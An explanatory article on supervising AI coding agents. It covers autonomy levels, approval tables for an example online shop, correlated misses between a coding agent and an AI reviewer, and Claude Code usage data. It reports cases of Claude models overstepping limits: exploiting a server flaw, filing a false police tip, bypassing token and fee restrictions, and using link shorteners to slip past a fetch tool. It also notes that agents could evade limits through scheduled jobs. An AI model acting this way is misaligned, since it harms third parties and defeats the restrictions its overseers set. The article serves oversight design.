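Suppose an agent works on the software for an online shop. It edits a "branch", a separate copy of the code, and the company later "merges" the changes into production, the version customers use. Safin and Balta apply the user roles to individual steps, so a step that pauses for approval is at level 4. On that basis, the company might rate four of the agent's actions as follows.

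| Action | User's role | Allowed level | Agency level | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Observer (5) | A3 | 3 | There is nothing to undo unless the agent reveals a secret |
| Editing a branch | Observer (5) | A3 | 4 | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |
| Merging to production | Approver (4) | A3 | 5 | The code, yes; its effects on customers, perhaps not |
| Deleting a database | Operator (1) | A2 | 5 | Only with a working backup |

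The allowed level is A3 both for edits made without approval and for merges that require approval, so the level alone doesn't determine what the company has to do. The next table lists possible trust requirements for each action.

| Action | Who approves it | Evidence needed first | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Nobody approves each one; the project's owner chooses the folders | Tests showing that the agent can't open anything else | Change any exposed passwords |
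| Editing a branch | Nobody approves each one; a developer sets the task | A complete record of changes, and a check that the branch can't affect customers | Discard the branch |
| Merging to production | A developer who understands the change | Passing tests that the agent can't alter, and an independent review | Release to a few customers first, and restore the old version if it fails |
| Deleting a database | The database's owner, who also runs the command | Confirmation that it is the right database, and a recent trial of the backup | Restore the backup |

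The company could also hide the database for 30 days before erasing it. That would lower the agency level from 5 to 4 during those 30 days, as long as somebody noticed any mistake in time.

Merging is the hardest of the four to supervise, because a company may merge code many times a day and no one can read all of it carefully. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes developers relying less on their own checks and more on evidence from the agent, such as passing tests and screenshots. Some also delegate approvals to a second AI agent, as in Codex Auto-review, where a separate agent approves actions at the boundary of what the coding agent may do.

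A second agent may miss the same flaws as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the problem mathematically. Let b be the chance that the coding agent writes a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of cases in which a flaw gets past both is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to fail in the same situations as the coding agent, which is more likely when the two models have similar training. Suppose the coding agent writes a flaw in 2% of its changes, and the reviewer misses 20% of the flaws that testers plant independently. If the two fail independently, 0.4% of changes contain a flaw that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses 60% of the coding agent's own flaws, the figure is 1.2%, three times as high. A company can measure this ratio before it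 relies on the reviewer.

Ghanem argues that conventional code-analysis programs and mathematical proofs can provide the second check instead of a person, restoring independence for the kinds of flaw they cover. People would still decide what the software should do, answer for the result and be able to stop the process. Ghanem would also base an agent's autonomy partly on how quickly someone has to act and whether an attacker could interfere. The online shop might therefore let its agent edit code freely, but restrict the agent when it works from bug reports written by strangers.

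### How people supervise coding agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an approval rate of 93%. Users can also turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%.

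Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

The longest agent turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to findings reposted in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. A summary by jc-aiwiki says these were turns at the 99.9th percentile, measured between October 2025 and January 2026, and that the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

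An approval rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch, and neither does the rate at which doctors override a diagnostic program. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user rejects 70 requests. A careful user might catch all 5 dangerous ones, while a user who rejects requests at random would catch fewer than one on average. The random user's detection share is 7%, which raises the permitted error rate only from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

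The rise in interruptions is more encouraging, because it suggests that experienced users still watch the agent after they stop approving each action. But some of the rise may simply be because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas users who approve each action can reject a request. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The interruption rate also has the same limitation as the approval rate. And interrupting doesn't help when an action is fast and irreversible, since an agent can delete a database before anyone can stop it.

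### Actions that nobody authorised

These figures describe the authority that users gave an agent. An agent may also take authority that nobody gave it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
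- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When a restriction kept Claude from finishing a task, the model looked for another way to finish it when it should have stopped.

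On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

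The model's authority was unclear in the Philadelphia case. Nobody told it to contact the police, but an instruction to carry out tasks on random pages didn't obviously rule that out. The cases involving tokens and fees are clearer because the models bypassed restrictions. When an agent at Feng's level 4 reaches a locked page, it asks for access or moves on. These models behaved more like level 5 agents, which keep trying, although nobody had decided to give them that level.

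Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. Fortune reports that it is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. For those evaluations, cutting access is the more dependable remedy because it works even if the model's behaviour doesn't improve.

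### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

Per-action approval lets a person catch a problem that nobody foresaw, such as a form that turns out to go to the police, but only if they notice it among many harmless requests. A developer who spends 10 seconds on each of 500 requests a day uses 83 minutes and has little time to understand any of them. If the company lets the agent read and edit freely within set limits, the developer can spend 10 minutes on each of three merges and finish in half an hour.

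Limits set in advance work even when nobody is watching, but only against actions that somebody thought to rule out. An agent that can't delete a database directly might be able to write a scheduled job that deletes it later. The link-shortening cases show a related weakness. A short link can get past a tool that checks the link an agent submits but not the page it leads to. Teams of agents may have more ways around these limits, because one agent may have permissions that another lacks. That is one reason to test agents together, as HAIG's individual-to-collective threshold would require.

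With escalation, the agent works within its limits and asks a person only about unusual or risky actions. This depends on the agent recognising those actions and stopping. In the cases Anthropic reported in October, the models mostly carried on after meeting a restriction. Escalation is therefore useful as an extra safeguard, but a company shouldn't rely on it for actions already known to be dangerous. For those, the company should build a checkpoint into the tool so that it can't act until a person has approved.

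The online shop would probably do best to limit what the agent can read and edit, and to require human approval only for merges and deletions. The company could widen the limits as it learns which mistakes are easy to reverse. It shouldn't remove the approval for deletions just because the agent has made thousands of harmless edits, since those edits are poor evidence of what it would do with a database.
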